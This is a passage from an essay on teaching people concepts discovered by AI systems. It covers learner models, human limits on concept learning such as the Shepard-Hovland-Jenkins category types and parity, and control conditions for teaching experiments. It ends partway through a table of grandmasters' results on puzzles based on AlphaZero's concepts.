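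ε (1 + δ₂) / (1 − δ₁)

For example, if the teacher aims for an error of 5% and each of its estimates is off by no more than half, the error will be at most 15%.

The guarantee applies only if the teacher has thought of every rule that the learner considers. A teacher who has never thought of bands gives them a probability of zero, and if the learner gives them any probability at all, no δ₁ below 1 satisfies the condition. The theorem covers a teacher who misjudges how much people favour colour over shape, but not one who never considered that people might expect a single peak.

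A teacher who has the right list of rules can still fail badly by misjudging the learner's learning rate, η. Devidze and colleagues prove that for any given error in the estimate, there are tasks on which the learner will be wrong at least half of the time. Suppose there are 100 wrong rules, each with the same prior as the right one, and a lesson contradicts every wrong rule three times. A teacher who assumes η = 0.9 expects each wrong rule's score to fall to a thousandth of its starting value, which leaves a 9% chance that the learner picks a wrong rule. If η is really 0.5, the scores fall only to an eighth, and the chance is 93%.

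In simulations of a lesson on moths and butterflies, Devidze and colleagues found that misjudging the learner's learning rate did harm mainly because it made the teacher stop at the wrong time. They suggest measuring the learner's progress during the lesson and stopping when the learner does well enough. Giving everyone the same 20 examples because a simulated learner needed 20 goes against this advice.

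Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, consider a teacher who doesn't know what kind of rule the learner has in mind. A small version of their construction has six items, each with three measurements:

| Items that belong | Items that do not |
|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (−1, −2, −3) |
| (2, 1, 3) | (−2, −1, −3) |
| (2, 3, 1) | (−2, −3, −1) |

The learner looks at only one measurement and tries to find a cut-off on it. If the teacher knows which one, two examples are enough. For the second measurement, these are (2, 1, 3) and (−2, −1, −3), the items closest to zero on it. A teacher who doesn't know must show all six items. If (2, 1, 3) were missing, a learner who looks at the second measurement could put the cut-off at 1.5 and get that item wrong. With k measurements, a teacher who doesn't know which one the learner uses needs 2k examples instead of two.

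This is a worst case, and random examples of an ordinary concept usually overlap more in what they teach. But it shows that a teacher who can't tell different kinds of learners apart may need a huge teaching set, even when each kind needs only a tiny one.

Quizzes can solve the problem. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who tests the learner between examples can keep the teaching set fairly close to the smallest possible size, without knowing what rules the learner considers. Their method may quiz the learner on every item repeatedly, so they recommend it for machines and not for people. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, similarly let a teacher set "exams" for a learner that uses different features from the teacher. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a robot learner instead tells its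 human teacher what it has understood, so that the teacher can drop false beliefs about the robot.

### Finding out what people assume

Researchers can check for a bad learner model by teaching one group with the algorithm's examples and another with random ones. Both groups should get the same number of examples, the same explanations and the same feedback. The algorithm should also produce several teaching sets, in case one happens to be poor. If the random examples work better, as they did with the Chinese characters, the algorithm's selection is at fault.

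Random examples can work better than an algorithm's chosen ones because they don't depend on a theory of the learner. Twenty random numbers between 0 and 100 will usually include one above 90, which is what the learner who considers bands needs. Even if the algorithm's examples work better, its model of the learner may still be seriously wrong. Milli and colleagues' chosen examples worked better than random ones in both experiments, although people's priors apparently differed from the network's.

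Asking learners what they think the rule is can also reveal misunderstandings that a simulated learner misses. Ouyang and Frank had online workers write examples to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits". They showed each set of examples to ten other people and asked them to guess the rule. Some thought the digits had to be in increasing order, which fits an example like 12345. Others who saw strings of a's thought that any repeated letter would do. The researchers' simulated learner did not include such rules, so calculations with it could not have revealed them. A teacher who knows that some learners expect increasing digits can rule that out with one more example, such as 58432.

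People can't always describe what they have learned, as the chick sexers show, and may make up a rule when asked. A stated rule is therefore good evidence only if it predicts the person's mistakes. For example, someone who says the digits must increase should reject 58432.

A more systematic method is to fit learner models to people's answers during the lesson. For each candidate model, the researcher calculates

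L = Σᵢ log P(answer i | examples seen before question i, model)

and prefers the model with the highest L. Consider someone who has seen 59 and 61 and now says that 95 does not belong. A learner who expects a cut-off would say this only by a slip, perhaps 5% of the time. If the learner who considers bands answers in proportion to their beliefs, they will say it 85% of the time. This one answer makes the second model 17 times as likely relative to the first, and a few more such answers would settle the question.

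The best-fitting model may still be poor if all the candidates are wrong, so researchers should check how well it predicts the answers of people whose data they did not use for fitting. They can also use it to simulate learners taking the lesson. If the simulated learners pass and real people fail, the model is missing something.

### Letting the teacher adapt

A teaching program can do this fitting during the lesson and choose its next example accordingly. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) presents such a program, called ATOM, and illustrates the idea with fractions. A pupil who says that 1/5 × 2/5 = 2/5 has probably applied the rule for addition, and needs multiplication problems with equal denominators. A pupil who says that 1/2 + 2/4 = 3/6 has made the opposite mistake, adding the numerators and the denominators separately, and needs addition problems.

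Human participants had ten minutes to work out a mystery function that turned some numbers x into ax + b and was undefined for others. A hint from a fictional "Dr. Smith" gave each person a false belief, either about b or about where the function was undefined. The teacher presented a number, the person guessed the result, and the teacher revealed the answer. ATOM identified the false belief that best explained the guesses so far and chose the next number to correct it.

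People learned faster with ATOM than with random examples, but the gain was statistically clear only for those with the false belief about undefined numbers. ATOM identified the type of false belief correctly 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

It is less certain that adapting to the learner was what helped. GPT-4, an older language model from OpenAI, taught people about as well as ATOM but identified their false beliefs only 53% of the time. Its examples may have been good ones for any learner. The human experiment had no teacher that picked informative examples without adapting them to the learner, so it cannot separate the effect of adapting from the effect of good examples. Ross and Andreas included such a teacher in their simulations, and ATOM did better than it, but the simulated students reasoned exactly as ATOM assumed.

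ATOM's task was also easy in one respect. The researchers had planted the false beliefs, so the learner's actual belief was always on ATOM's list. With a new machine concept, nobody knows in advance what people will wrongly assume, so asking them is a useful first step.

In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), people learned how an AI system behaves through adaptive lessons that combined demonstrations, tests, feedback and remedial examples. The lessons reduced the regret in their test answers (how far the answers fell short of the best possible ones) by 43% compared with a baseline. People did not rate their own understanding any higher, so the benefit would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

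To test whether adaptation itself makes the difference, researchers can pair up participants. The program adapts its examples to one member's answers and gives the other member the identical sequence with the same feedback. If the participants whose answers shaped the sequence do better, the sequence was wrong for many of their partners, and an earlier failure with fixed examples is weak evidence that the concept is unlearnable. If both groups do equally badly, the program may still be working from the wrong list of learners' beliefs, so the researchers should ask both groups what rule they were following before concluding that the concept can't be learned.

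## Concepts that exceed human memory and reasoning

Some lessons fail even though the examples are good and the teacher has judged the learner correctly. The concept may require people to keep track of more than they can. This claim about human limits is easily confused with the weaker claim that nobody has the concept yet.

### New concepts and unlearnable ones

Been Kim, a computer scientist at Google DeepMind who worked on the AlphaZero study, pictures human and machine knowledge as two overlapping regions. In Schut and colleagues' version, H is roughly what humans know, M is what a machine knows, and M − H is what only the machine knows.

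H grows whenever people learn something. If a grandmaster learns one of AlphaZero's concepts, that concept moves from M − H into H, so a concept can be outside H even though people are able to learn it. To ask about human limits, we need a third region, L, which contains everything people could learn within stated limits. Only machine concepts outside L are unlearnable within those limits; the ones inside L but outside H are just new to people.

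Schut and colleagues selected concepts for novelty and teachability. A concept counted as novel if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and as teachable if it helped another AI agent that did not already know it. Neither criterion shows whether a concept is in L, because novelty depends on how people have played so far and the teachability test used a machine as the student. The researchers had to teach the concepts to people to find that out.

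### Six ways to sort eight objects

Better evidence of a human limit comes from teaching many concepts that differ in some measurable property, such as the number of features a person must consider together. If a limit is responsible, scores should fall steadily as that number rises, even when people have good examples, plenty of practice and a clear explanation of the rule. If the decline disappears with this help, people may just be slow to think of the harder rules on their own.

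The best-known experiment of this kind is by the American psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, in *Learning and Memorization of Classifications* (1961). Their eight objects were small or large, white or black, and square or triangular. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight as members of a category, but many have the same structure. "The squares" and "the black ones", for example, both depend on a single feature. Only six types remain:

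| Type | An example of the four objects that belong | Difficulty for learners |
|---|---|---|
| I | The squares | Easiest |
| II | The white squares and the black triangles | Second easiest |
| III | The squares except the large black one, plus the large white triangle | Intermediate |
| IV | The squares except the large black one, plus the small white triangle | Intermediate |
| V | The squares except the large black one, plus the large black triangle | Intermediate |
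| VI | The small white square, large black square, large white triangle and small black triangle | Hardest |

In Types III, IV and V, someone who says that only the squares belong will be right about six of the eight objects and has to learn two exceptions. In Type VI, no single feature helps, because half of the squares belong, as do half of the white objects and half of the small ones. Changing any one feature of an object always moves it to the other category.

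People could memorise eight objects, but *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* points out that the differences in difficulty persist. Psychologists often take this as a sign that learners look for rules.

### The length of the shortest rule

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a concept is hard to learn if even its shortest description is long. He wrote each concept as a formula with "and", "or" and "not", and counted how many times features appear in it. Type II, for example, is "(square and white) or (triangle and black)", which has a count of four. His counts for the six types were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches their order of difficulty.

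Feldman then tested 41 types of concept with three or four features on 215 people. He told them they were looking at species of amoeba. They studied all the objects, which were already sorted into members and non-members, for 10 to 20 seconds and then classified each one from memory. Scores fell as the length of each concept's formula increased. Formula length, together with whether the smaller or the larger group was labelled as the species, explained about half of the variation in scores.

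The perfect match with the classic order is partly an accident. Finding the shortest formula is a hard problem, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed some shorter ones. He counted six mentions for Type III, but "(square and small) or (white and large)" describes it with four, the same as Type II. Type IV needs only five.

The length also depends on which words the formula may use. If "exactly one of" is allowed as a basic expression, Type II needs only two mentions and Type VI three, fewer than Types III and IV. By this measure, Type VI should be fairly easy, but people find it hard. This suggests that "exactly one of" doesn't come naturally to them, though a teacher might be able to change that.

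A neural network can show the same order of difficulty for a reason other than limited memory. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, trained a network on 10,000 concepts drawn from a distribution that favours short formulas. When the network learned the six types from examples, it made the fewest errors on Type I and the most on Type VI, and mostly followed the human order in between. Its earlier training had biased the network towards short rules. People may have a similar bias, which would make long rules hard for them to discover even if they could use those rules once someone had explained them.

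We can't tell how hard a concept will be for people from how quickly some network learned it, because some networks differ from people in which concepts they learn more slowly. Hanson, Caglar and Hanson (2018), in *Attentional Bias in Human Category Learning*, used rectangles that differed in height and in the position of a line inside them. People find it easier to sort such figures by one feature than by a combination of both. A network with one hidden layer learned both kinds of category equally fast, but a network with three hidden layers was slower on the combination, as people are.

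### Same concepts, different order

Kurtz, Levering and colleagues reported in 2013 that Type II was easier than Types III to V only under particular instructions, which encouraged people to look for a rule or pay attention to certain features. If the order of difficulty came entirely from the structure of the concepts, changing the instructions or the pictures should not affect it.

How hard a concept is to learn also depends on the pictures used. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, replaced the classic shapes with patterned squares that differed subtly. During training, people were right 71% of the time on Type II and 72% on Type IV. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested 288 people with features that viewers tend to perceive as a whole, as they do with the brightness and saturation of a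 colour. With these features, Type II was harder than Types III, IV and V. According to *REFRESH*, a paper on models of similarity, even the choice of which feature is irrelevant can decide whether Type II has an advantage.

Type VI usually remains the hardest, but its difficulty varies widely. Morgan and Johansen (2020), in *Comparing methods of category learning*, taught four of the types with drawings of rockets that had wide or narrow wings, a long or short stripe, and a large or small booster. After 320 training trials, people learning Type VI with the rockets scored roughly 30 to 50 percentage points lower than people in an earlier experiment who were taught the same concept with simple shapes, even though the rockets' features were easy to see.

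Morgan and Johansen suspected that the features were hard to put into words because wings, stripes and boosters all varied in size. In a second experiment, they used a blue or green stripe, a pointed or rounded cone, and wide or narrow wings. They also shortened the category names. Scores rose by about 4 to 10 points on Type VI and about 10 to 20 on Type II.

Most people still failed to learn Type VI, but 21% of those who succeeded described a rule that works. They remembered one rocket and compared every other with it. A rocket that differed in two features belonged to the same category, and a rocket that differed in one or all three belonged to the other.

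Some psychologists have overlooked this rule. Kurtz wrote in 2005 that Type VI has no regularities and that people can master it only by rote. *Learning Type I and Type II regularities* also calls Type VI unstructured. Specialists missed the pattern in just eight objects, so researchers should be slow to conclude that a machine concept has no pattern people could use.

### How many variables at once

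Graeme Halford, a psychologist at the University of Queensland, looked for a limit more directly. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), he and his colleagues gave bar charts to 30 academics and graduate students used to interpreting such data, and asked them to choose the wording that correctly described each chart. A chart with two variables might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. With a third variable, such as icing, the difference between the flavours might depend on whether the cake is iced.

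Halford and his colleagues designed the problems so that people could not easily split them into smaller ones. They also kept the amount of text and number of bars as similar as possible between the levels they compared. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly from three variables to four, and with five, people did no better than guessing. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the limit.

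This is much better evidence of a limit than a single failed lesson, because performance fell as a measured property of the problem increased, and the participants had relevant experience. According to the University of Queensland (2005), their confidence also fell, and workers who face too many variables may simplify the task by leaving something out. Learners who do this in a teaching experiment should make consistent mistakes that a rule with fewer variables would predict.

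In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) define the limit on human processing by how complex a relation people can process, whereas older theories counted the items people can store. *The Magical Mystery Four* estimates that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in the central store of working memory.

What counts as one meaningful item depends on what a person already knows. The digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 are four items to someone who reads them one by one, but a single item to someone who recognises the year the Second World War ended. Psychologists call this *chunking*. Experts in a subject know many such chunks, so they may be able to manage a concept that overloads a beginner.

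### Irrelevant features and unused ones

People can also struggle to learn a concept that depends on one feature when they have to find it among many others. Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues, in *Do Additional Features Help or Hurt Category Learning?*, showed 886 people drawings of amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 legs. Each leg came in two forms. In one condition, a single leg predicted the species 90% of the time and the others were irrelevant. People were told the right answer after each of 100 trials. Those who saw 16 legs scored about 15 percentage points lower overall than those who saw 4.

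When every leg predicted the species 90% of the time, the number of legs made no clear difference. The same was true in a second experiment, with 888 people, for legs that were 80% or 70% reliable. But the learners were wasting a lot of information. If each leg is right 70% of the time, someone who knows which form goes with which species can choose the species that most legs indicate, tossing a coin if there is a tie. This person would be right 78% of the time with 4 legs and 95% with 16. The participants averaged 63% in the last 20 trials, less than the 70% they would have got by consistently following any one leg.

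Vong and colleagues compared people with several computer models. A model that learned about and used only one leg at a time came close to human scores. A model that used all the legs did better than people in every condition. This suggests that limited capacity kept people from combining the features.

However, the session took about 12 minutes, and nobody had told the participants to count votes. Most people could probably do it, though slowly, with a card showing which form of each leg went with which species. The experiment therefore shows a limit on what people learn from feedback in a short session without aids.

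### Odd or even

Suppose each object has ten features that can be on or off, and an object belongs to the category if an odd number of its features are on. Computer scientists call this property *parity*. The same rule with three features gives a Type VI category.

By most measures, ten-feature parity is a terrible concept to learn. There are 1,024 objects, and 512 of them belong. We can build a formula for it from "and", "or" and "not" by splitting the features into two groups. The total is odd if exactly one of the groups has an odd number of features on, and writing this out requires the formula for each group twice. The number of mentions, F, for n features split into groups of k and n − k is therefore

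F(n) = 2 × [F(k) + F(n − k)], with F(1) = 1

This gives 10 mentions for three features, the same as Feldman's count, and 112 for ten.

Someone who knows nine of an object's ten features still cannot tell whether it belongs to the category, because the answer depends on the tenth. Similarity is misleading, since changing any single feature moves the object to the other category. Volunteers who saw each object for a second and learned only from feedback would very probably still be guessing after hundreds of trials.

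Yet a child could sort these objects by pointing at each feature that is on and saying "odd, even, odd" until none are left. The only thing to remember is the last word. The child may occasionally slip, but two slips cancel out. If the chance of a slip is p for each of n features, the final answer is right with probability

[1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ] / 2

With a 1% chance of a slip on each feature, the chance of a correct answer is 97% for three features, 91% for ten and 57% for a hundred. Counting aloud therefore has a limit, but ticking off each feature on paper would make slips rarer and raise that limit.

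Better notation helps too. If the learner draws a dot for every feature that is on and pairs the dots, an odd number visibly leaves one dot over. The learner can also chunk the features by taking them two at a time and counting the pairs in which only one feature is on. There are at most five such pairs, and the object belongs exactly when their number is odd.

Each step of these methods stays within the limit Halford and his colleagues found, because a person who counts aloud only has to combine the last word with the next feature. Their experiment made it hard to divide the problem in this way. So before researchers call a machine concept unlearnable because it involves ten interacting variables, they also need reason to think that people can't break it into manageable steps with the time and aids they are allowed.

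Finding the steps may be much harder than following them. A teacher could show an object with every feature off, which doesn't belong, and ten objects that each have a different feature on, which all belong. These eleven examples are enough for a learner who expects the rule to depend on whether an odd or even number of certain features are on. Most people would probably conclude that an object belongs if any feature is on, which fits the examples equally well. If they then fail the test, it is because the teacher misjudged their prior, not because of their memory.

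### The cognitive window

Stephen Muggleton, Lun Ai and colleagues have studied how complex a machine's explanation can be before it stops helping people. Their programs learn logical rules, which the researchers can turn into text or pictures. According to Ai and colleagues' study of sorting, an early experiment found that such rules helped people with simple classification tasks. In a later experiment, some explanations of how to play a simple two-player game improved people's understanding and others worsened it.

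The researchers explain the difference with a *cognitive window*. An explanation has to be simple enough for people to take in, and the rule has to take few enough steps for them to carry out. These requirements can conflict. "Try every order until the weights go up from left to right" is a short recipe for sorting, but a person with ten objects might have to try 3,628,800 orders. A table with the right answer for every starting order would be quick to use, but nobody could memorise it.

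An explanation outside the window may do harm because people spend their study time on a rule they can't use instead of working out a simpler strategy of their own. To estimate how much work a rule takes, the researchers look at what a computer has to do to run it as a program. This makes the theory testable, provided that they make the estimate before they see anyone's scores. If they decided afterwards that every harmful explanation must have been outside the window, no result could disprove the theory.

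The window applies to explanations, and the same concept can be explained in many ways. The formula with 112 mentions is too complex to explain ten-feature parity to people, but "count the features that are on and see if the number is odd" is well within the window. A harmful explanation is therefore a reason to look for a better one before concluding that the concept is unlearnable. Presentation also matters. Ai and colleagues cite several studies which found that explanations often don't help people who have no concrete problem to apply them to.

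Programmers can also build a human limit into the machine from the start. Ai and colleagues describe a program that learned to play chess endgames. Its designers limited the number of rules in each definition, based on an old estimate that working memory holds about seven chunks.

### Human concepts that fade inside a chess network

Some researchers look inside a network for signs of a gap between human and machine thinking, without teaching anyone. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined an 18-layer network that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They trained *probes*, small programs that predict from one layer's activity whether a position illustrates a human concept. The six concepts included knight outposts (advanced squares where enemy pawns can't easily chase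 a knight away) and control of the centre.

The probes were accurate up to 85% of the time in the early layers, but accuracy had typically dropped to 50–65% by layer 15. Guessing would give 50% if half of the positions contain the concept. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers, which they credit with the network's strength, drift towards "alien" representations.

A probe can fail to detect a concept even when the information is there. One of the three kinds of probe received the activity of a whole layer, while the simplest kind received only one part of it. Yet on ordinary chess positions, the whole-layer probe scored 57–67% and the simplest scored 77–86%, probably because there were too few positions to train the whole-layer probe well. The concepts may likewise be present in the deeper layers in a form that none of the probes could detect.

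The same doubt applies to a second test, which used positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. On these positions, probes trained only on ordinary chess did about 8 percentage points worse on average, though the paper's text gives the drop as 10–20%. Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the network relies on memorised patterns. But it may instead show that the probes rely on patterns specific to ordinary chess.

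Even if a human concept really disappears, its replacement may be easy to learn. Someone who counts aloud how many of ten features are on can end up with a single word, "odd" or "even". If each feature is on or off at random, that word contains no information about whether the third feature was on, so a probe for that feature would score 50%. Similarly, a chess network may use control of the centre to choose a move and then keep only the move.

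Lomasov and colleagues did not identify what the deeper layers represent instead or try to teach it to anyone. Schut and colleagues did try to teach concepts from AlphaZero, which they found using a method that Lomasov and colleagues later adapted. They chose concepts that contained something missing from human games, yet all four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples. A similar lesson based on layer 15 of the network Lomasov and colleagues studied would be a much better test of whether its concepts are beyond chess players.

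## Control conditions that separate the explanations

Suppose someone tries to teach chess players a concept from layer 15, and they learn nothing. The concept may be beyond them, or the lesson may have been too poor to teach anyone any concept. Medical researchers face the same uncertainty when a drug trial finds no effect, and their solution also works for teaching experiments.

### Could the experiment have succeeded?

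A trial has *assay sensitivity* if it can distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. This definition comes from the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an international guideline usually called ICH E10. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't have detected an effective drug. According to the guideline, well-run trials regularly fail to show that standard drugs for depression, anxiety or angina beat a placebo, even though many other trials have shown that they do.

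The guideline recommends a trial that randomly assigns patients to the new drug, a placebo or a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new one doesn't, the trial could detect an effect, so the failure is evidence against the new drug. If neither beats the placebo, we learn very little about the new drug.

A teaching experiment can include a positive control, which is a concept that people like the participants are known to be able to learn. Researchers teach the machine concept to one group and the control concept to another, using the same number of examples, the same feedback and the same kind of test. If neither group learns its concept, the procedure is suspect.

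The comparison with medicine is inexact because a drug trial keeps the disease the same and changes the drug, whereas a positive control concept keeps the teaching the same and changes what people have to learn. This is a bit like testing a painkiller on headaches to find out whether a trial on back pain could have worked, so the result is useful only if the two concepts are similar enough.

### Choosing a positive control of the right difficulty

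Success with a control concept proves little if the concept is too easy. The volunteers who could not sort figures by the colour of one segment did learn to sort them by overall colour. This shows that they were paying attention and that the display worked, but not that 500 trials are enough to learn a subtle concept.

Ideally, the control would be exactly as hard for people as the machine concept. But nobody knows how hard the machine concept is for people, or whether they can learn it at all, since that is what the experiment is meant to find out. Researchers can avoid this circle by matching the concepts on properties they can measure without teaching either of them to anyone:

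- how well people can see the difference, as measured by d′ in a same-or-different test
- how many features the rule uses, and how many irrelevant ones vary alongside them
- how often the best simple rule gives the right answer
- how many examples a simple learning program needs

Two concepts can match on several such measures and still differ greatly in difficulty. In the classic experiments with eight objects, Types IV and VI both depend on three features that are equally easy to see, but people find Type VI much harder. A series of control concepts running from easy to hard is therefore safer than a single one, much as drug researchers test several doses.

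Suppose a machine concept depends on five features. If people learn control concepts with up to three features but fail with four, the procedure already fails on concepts simpler than the machine concept, so their failure with five features is not evidence of a problem specific to that concept. If they instead learn controls with up to six features, the obstacle is more likely to be something particular to the machine concept or its teaching set.

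The control concepts also have to be new to the learners, because someone who already knows a concept will pass the test after any lesson. Researchers should choose these concepts before seeing any scores, or they may be tempted to dismiss an inconvenient control as too easy or too hard.

### What each control can rule out

A positive control shows that a procedure can work, but not why it failed on the machine concept. Other controls each test a narrower explanation:

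| Control | Result | What this makes unlikely | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched positive control concept | People learn it | The procedure can't teach anything this hard | Bad examples of the machine concept, or a limit specific to it |
| Retest without teaching | Untaught people do not improve | Taught people improved because of practice or an easier second test | They tried harder after a lesson |
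| Shuffled labels | People do not improve | Taught people improved just by looking at the items | They learned a side clue instead of the concept |
| Random examples | People fail with these too | The algorithm chose bad examples | There were too few examples |
| Second teaching method | People fail with this too | The first method was at fault | Both methods have the same flaw |
| Student network taught from the same examples | It learns | The examples don't contain the concept | People lack something the network has |
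| Learners of different expertise | Experts and beginners both fail | Beginners lacked background knowledge | An obstacle affects everyone |
| Telling the rule | People still fail | They could not find the relevant feature | They can't see it or keep track of it, or the rule is poor |

The simplest control is a retest without a lesson, but researchers often leave it out and only compare people's scores before and after the lesson. The FDA guideline classes drug trials of this sort as uncontrolled, because patients may get better for other reasons. The study of chicks is an exception. Half of the novices sorted the pictures twice without instructions, and they did not improve. A retest doesn't control for the effort people put in once they have had a lesson. Controlling for that effort requires a comparison group that gets a dummy lesson of the same length, like a placebo.

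In the *shuffled labels* condition, a negative control, people see the same examples and get just as much feedback, but the experimenter has reassigned the labels at random, so there is nothing to learn. In a small experiment with ten examples in each of two categories, about one shuffle in eleven leaves 14 or more of the 20 labels correct, which may be enough to teach part of the concept. Leaving exactly half of the labels in each category correct is safer. People may also give up when the feedback makes no sense, which makes them an unfair comparison for people who kept trying.

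Even if people learn from the real labels and not from the shuffled ones, they may have learned the wrong thing. If most photographs of male retinas came from one clinic, learners could learn to recognize the tint of that clinic's camera. Shuffling the labels would remove this clue along with the real one. To catch the problem, researchers need to test people on photographs from a different clinic.

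*Random examples* of the machine concept show whether an algorithm's selection helped or, as with the Chinese characters, did harm. Random items from outside the concept show whether people would have improved after any lesson on similar material.

Another useful control changes only the order of the examples. Besides exaggerating features, Talbot and colleagues had their system select training pictures by predicted difficulty and show the easy ones first. When they scrambled the order of the selected pictures, learners did as well or better. The selection had helped because it made the training pictures easier overall, and the order had contributed nothing. Without the scrambled condition, they could easily have credited the improvement to the order.

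A *second teaching method* resembles the known drug in a medical trial, since the concept stays the same. In the circuit study, Ai and colleagues assigned 40 of the 144 people they analysed to learn from examples alone, 62 to get machine-written explanations and 42 to get short explanations written by experts. In the planned analyses, the three groups did not differ reliably on circuits or on two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

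The expert-written explanations had no clear overall effect either, and helped only in the exploratory analysis of people who had started well. If we treat them as the known drug, the trial did not demonstrate assay sensitivity, and with about 40 people in two of the groups, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. This weakens the case against the machine-written explanations, which may have been useless or may have helped in a way the trial was too insensitive to show. Both groups that got explanations also saw highlighting in their feedback that the others did not, so even a clear advantage could not have been attributed to the words alone.

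Another useful control for a machine's lesson is a lesson from a person. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learn a task from earlier participants, over several generations. Some lineages begin with an AI system that uses a counterintuitive strategy, while others consist only of humans. If people in both kinds of lineage improved equally, the benefit would come from having any teacher. The researchers also had participants write down their strategy before and after learning from others, and predicted that the counterintuitive strategy would appear more often in the lineages with AI. This is a good check on whether people learned the machine's particular idea, which a higher score alone can't show.

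Comparing *learners of different expertise* is useful mainly when their results differ. If only the experts learn, the beginners probably lacked some background knowledge, and researchers could try teaching them that first. If only the beginners learn, the experts' habits may be interfering with learning. In the retina study, ophthalmologists and laypeople improved equally, so neither explanation is needed.

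*Telling the rule* requires a rule that people can state, and with many machine concepts nobody has one. The rule participants are told can also be the researchers' own summary of the machine's concept rather than the concept itself, as may have happened in the retina study.

### How the AlphaZero concepts were chosen

The AlphaZero study used a student network as a control more thoroughly than any other study discussed so far. It first appeared as a preprint in 2023. The revised version in the journal PNAS, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the number of puzzles that the grandmasters solved.

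AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. For each position, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as another list, v, of the same length. They measure how strongly the concept is present in a position with activations z by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written v · z.

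To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line that it had considered and rejected. They looked for the v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations at step t of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is those at the same step of the rejected line. The condition means that the concept must be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one, so v captures something that AlphaZero's plan seems to bring about. For something the plan seems to prevent, the inequality is reversed. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple. A v of all zeros would also meet the condition as written, so in practice the condition has to include a minimum difference between the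 two lines.

One pair of lines leaves many possible solutions, so the researchers added more rejected lines that branched off at later moves. They took positions from games in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, preferred different moves. The stronger version had probably learned late in training whatever guided its choices in these positions.

This produced a large number of candidates, many of which applied to only one position or represented ideas that people already know. The researchers then filtered them in two stages.

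The first filter was a teaching experiment with a network as the student. For each concept, the researchers collected *prototypes*, positions in which v again separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some prototypes and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

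The other filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining v from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games, and then from activation patterns in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the better approximation, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

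We can't use the grandmasters' results to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had already passed a test of teachability. The 97.6% doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable either, because so many of the candidates were familiar or too narrow.

### What the student network can tell us

As a control for the student network, other copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also imitating the finished program's moves. They improved much less than the copies that trained on prototypes, so a strong teacher alone did not explain the gain. Memory did not explain it either, because the researchers tested the students on new positions.

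If a grandmaster then fails to learn such a concept, the reason is probably not that its prototypes have nothing in common. But the student had several advantages over a human. It was an earlier version of its teacher, so they shared a design and much of their training. It trained on the prototypes up to 50 times, and it could imitate how strongly AlphaZero favoured every possible move. The grandmasters studied four prototypes of each concept once, and saw the lines that AlphaZero considered best. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues acknowledge that what is teachable to a network may not be teachable to people. A network trained only on human games would have been harder to teach, and probably a better stand-in for a grandmaster.

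Students trained on a concept's prototypes also improved on random positions, and by more than students trained on random positions did. From the prototypes, the students evidently learned something about AlphaZero's play in general as well as the concept the prototypes were supposed to illustrate. The same may have happened with the grandmasters in the human study.

### Four grandmasters

All four participants held or had held world championship titles. In phase 1, each tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. In phase 2, they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They worked at home. According to the preprint, they had two hours for each test and one hour to study the solutions. With 12 puzzles, that allowed ten minutes for each puzzle and five for each solution.

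One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without this weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

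All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves in phase 3. The preprint gives percentages and the journal version gives counts:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
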